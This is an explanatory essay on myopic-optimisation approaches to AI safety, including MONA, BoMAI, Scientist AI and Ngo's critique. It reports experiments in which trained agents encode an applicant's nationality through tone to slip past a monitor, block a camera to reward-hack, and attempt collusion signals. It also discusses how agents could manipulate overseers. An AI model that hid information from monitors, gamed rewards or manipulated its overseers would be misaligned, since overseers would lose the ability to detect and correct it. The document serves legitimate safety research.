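In the loan task, Gemini had to judge invented loan applications without regard to nationality. It first rewrote each application, with a monitor penalising any mention of nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

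After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor rarely objected. The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with almost no money left over each year as having a low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed the thin margin and called for caution. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without considering nationality.

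The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before training.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world that allows longer plans. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box fall in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in both boxes. An agent trained with good approval to look one step ahead pushed in one box, while an agent trained to look far ahead blocked the camera. When the approval contained larger random errors, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but even with large errors, some look-ahead lengths gave good results without the hack.

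The approval in the grid world came from a policy that already behaved as intended. The experiment therefore shows what a short-sighted agent can do when its overseer knows how to do the task, which is the easiest case for MONA. In the programming and loan tasks, the approval was less perfect, but each task had only two steps.

The researchers also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signalling through the size of the opening bid, but they always went back to normal bidding, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. The team blames the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once.

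*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original team's released data to confirm their figures for a neural network on the grid task. After ordinary training, the network hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath did not train the networks again, so this is not an independent replication.

Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One model estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned much. The absence of hacking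 is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes a task has few chances to cheat at it.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

An overseer could judge actions more accurately by waiting to see what they lead to. But the approval would then depend on later situations, which would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. They passed the rewritten application to a frozen decision-maker, which training no longer changed, and used the success of its decision as approval instead of a model's rating of the text. Although training still covered only one step at a time, the agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the decision-maker responded to tone.

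The researchers list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They expect the best choice will often be to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, as in their main experiments.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer to finish the task in person | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
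| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Rejects good moves whose purpose the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may notice a hidden hint and bet on high reward without mentioning it |
| Finishes the task from that point and looks at the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Hacks that work in the simulation earn approval |
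| Watches the agent finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the program could recognise the test questions and return memorised answers. Similarly, a chatbot can flatter its user within one reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They concede that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for agents far more capable than people.

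Developers can let the agent look M steps ahead before the approval takes over. Looking further ahead usually makes the agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues built a small task in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points, the maximum, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. An agent with a short look-ahead can also complete a longer hack if the preparation happens to earn reward early. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

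Performance suffers most where the reward is reliable and people's foresight is poor. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where leading players first took its move 37 for a blunder. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose hacks they think developers can usually detect and correct. They want it ready for systems that can hide their hacks, or for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

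### An agent in a sealed room

Some tasks need a long exchange that no overseer can judge one step at a time. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) present BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), an agent that plans across a whole episode, but the episode is isolated from the outside world.

The agent BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer assigns zero reward to any remaining steps and ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode. A plan to gain power outside the room could take effect only after the door opened, when the agent had already received all of that reward.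 The agent could still gain reward by misleading the operator inside the room.

The agent learns by weighing many possible models of its world and acting on the most probable one. Sometimes it hands a whole episode to a *mentor*, a second person who chooses the actions. The probability of this is

min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a positive constant and the information gain is what the agent expects to learn about the world and the mentor. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and this probability falls towards zero.

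Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows, where V is the expected reward in an episode. In other words, any lasting shortfall behind the mentor eventually becomes smaller than whatever margin one picks. They suspect that the agent would far outperform the mentor, but they don't prove it. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing are among the possibilities the agent considers. To ensure this, the agent would have to consider something like every computable world, so no real computer could run it.

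The sealed room ensures safety only if the agent believes that outside events cannot affect its reward. It might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes this number. As in the box-and-camera argument, its past experience might not rule this out.

Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode, to steer it away from models in which outside events affect the reward. Each model's starting weight includes the factor β raised to the amount of memory the model needs, where β is between 0 and 1. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches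 1 as β approaches 0.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Across ten simulated control tasks, the researchers found that successful programs tended to use wider neural networks when the task had more variables, from 20 units for a car with two variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. They say this suggests that experiments could test the assumption, and they don't claim to have settled it. The theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes pass before the agent is harmless.

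The agent could still be useful for long-range work. An operator could ask it for a promising research agenda, reward it if the agenda is convincing, and give the agenda to people outside to carry out. But the agent would be rewarded for a convincing agenda even if it is flawed. Cohen and colleagues expect faulty answers but don't consider them a disaster, because people can discover the fault, send in better-informed operators and try again. That works for a failed experiment, but less well if people act on a bad plan and can't undo the damage. This could happen even though the agent gained nothing by causing the damage.

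### Does good approval bring the problem back?

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued in 2020 that short-sighted optimisation makes training much harder without clearly making it safer. With ordinary reward, people only have to recognise a good result, and the agent learns which actions led to it. If the agent is trained on approval of each action instead, the supervisor has to know in advance why that action will help. For example, it is easy to reward a Go program for winning, but hard to judge its every move when it plays better than its judges.

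Nor does training for immediate approval ensure that the agent thinks only about the present. If an overseer bases approval on long-run results, the agent can gain by predicting those results itself. Ngo also shows that any approval function M has an ordinary reward function R with the same best behaviour:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the overseer gives the robot 50 points for docking and would give 60 for the best action after that. At γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for docking is 50 − 0.9 × 60 = −4. A far-sighted robot would accept the −4 because the next step brings its total to 50.

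Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does as well as a perfect far-sighted one if approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect. But if the reward has a loophole, the best possible policy exploits it, and such approval would favour actions that prepare for the exploit. An overseer who valued each action only by how much dust the agent could later collect would approve of tipping over the plant pot. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer judging actions by what people want, and withholding approval from steps that serve no purpose they recognise.

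Ngo doubts that this difference still exists when the overseer is good enough to train a competent agent. Imagine an agent that writes novels one paragraph at a time and plans to work pro-AI propaganda into the book. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest, reads the predicted propaganda, and is persuaded to give a higher score. If the overseer can't predict the book in that much detail, the manipulation fails, but the overseer also can't train any agent whose work depends on such details. For example, an agent that builds a rocket may need approval for a particular bolt months before anyone uses it.

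People who defend short-sighted training grant that it may still produce far-sighted thinking. Their main reply is that a small error in a supervisor's approval usually makes one action look slightly better than it is, whereas a small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, because the agent searches for whatever sequence of actions earns the most. For example, a program in a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points, and a person judging each move would have stopped approving. A dangerous plan needs many mistaken approvals in a row. Ngo answers that these judgements are not independent, because the supervisor bases them all on the same forecast and the same idea of a good outcome.

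They also disagree about how capable the overseer will be. Defenders expect teams of people and AI assistants to form an overseer more capable than the agent, so its approval can reward strategies the agent's developers would never have found. Ngo thinks even a very capable overseer would do better if it could look at results.

One compromise is to wait until a task is over and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo accepts that this would recover much of the lost information, but says it would make manipulation possible again. The frozen decision-maker in the loan task was a later example of outcome-based approval that had this effect. The MONA experiments are evidence for the defenders' view on another point, because short-sighted training prevented hacks when approval ignored outcomes. They don't resolve Ngo's doubt about competence, since people already knew how to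 do all three tasks. Ngo preferred to add some short-sighted supervision to mostly far-sighted training.

### Imitators and predictors

An agent that imitates people learns their foresight without being scored on results. During training, it loses points for differing from what the person would have done, so it gains nothing by manipulating anyone's opinion of the outcome.

Imitation also copies people's mistakes. Suppose that when the battery is low, an expert drives to the dock half the time, which leads to 80 more points, and keeps cleaning half the time, which leads to 60. A perfect imitator averages 70. If the overseer knows these values, a MONA agent always docks and gets 80. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval is exact in this way, MONA never does worse than the expert. But MONA improves on the expert one decision at a time, so the agent can still miss strategies that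 need several unfamiliar moves.

In the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), critics doubted that imitation avoids the problem. They argued that solving hard real-world problems takes far-sighted reasoning, and that a system that imitates such reasoning well enough shares its dangers. One of them asked whether every sufficiently powerful objective might be far-sighted, with short-sighted ones confined to toy examples. Nobody has proved this, and MONA's programming agent is a small counterexample because it wrote better programs than the far-sighted agent, although only on a task with a flawed reward.

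In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and other researchers proposed a "Scientist AI" that would not act at all. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Its training would reward only accurate explanation and prediction. Such a system could forecast the effects of a policy over fifty years, or however far its theories allowed, without preferring any outcome.

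Bengio and colleagues would also use the system to guard against harmful actions by agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This reverses the usual division of work in MONA, where people can supply the foresight the agent lacks.

Someone could still build a long-term planning agent by using the forecasts to pick the best of many plans, and the designers still have to prevent the system from choosing forecasts for their effects. It is also an open question whether anyone can train such a system to match the abilities of models that learn by acting.

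### Who would choose the short-sighted agent?

Joe Carlsmith argues that buyers will want agents with long-term objectives. A drug company whose products take ten years to develop, for example, would want an agent that works towards getting a drug approved. A short-sighted agent that needs people to sign off on its steps would be slower and more expensive. The company would benefit from using the far-sighted agent, but much of the risk would fall on everyone else.

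Having an overseer supply the foresight takes a lot of work. If a task has 1,000 actions and the overseer needs 30 seconds to judge each, approving one attempt takes more than eight hours, while checking only the final result might take a few minutes. Developers could train a model to reproduce the overseer's judgements, as Heath tried to do, but the agent would then have an incentive to exploit that model's errors.

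How much a buyer gives up also depends on how far ahead extra intelligence helps. If Barak and Edelman are right that the advantage of extra intelligence shrinks over long periods, people lose little by choosing the ten-year strategy themselves and giving the AI work they can judge within days or weeks. If an AI could plan a decade much better than its overseers, requiring their approval would limit it most on long-range plans, where it would be most useful.

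A short-sighted agent can also be the better product when the far-sighted one learns to exploit its reward, but buyers may not be able to tell which is better. Someone who compared the two programming agents by their training rewards would have picked the one that wrote worse programs.
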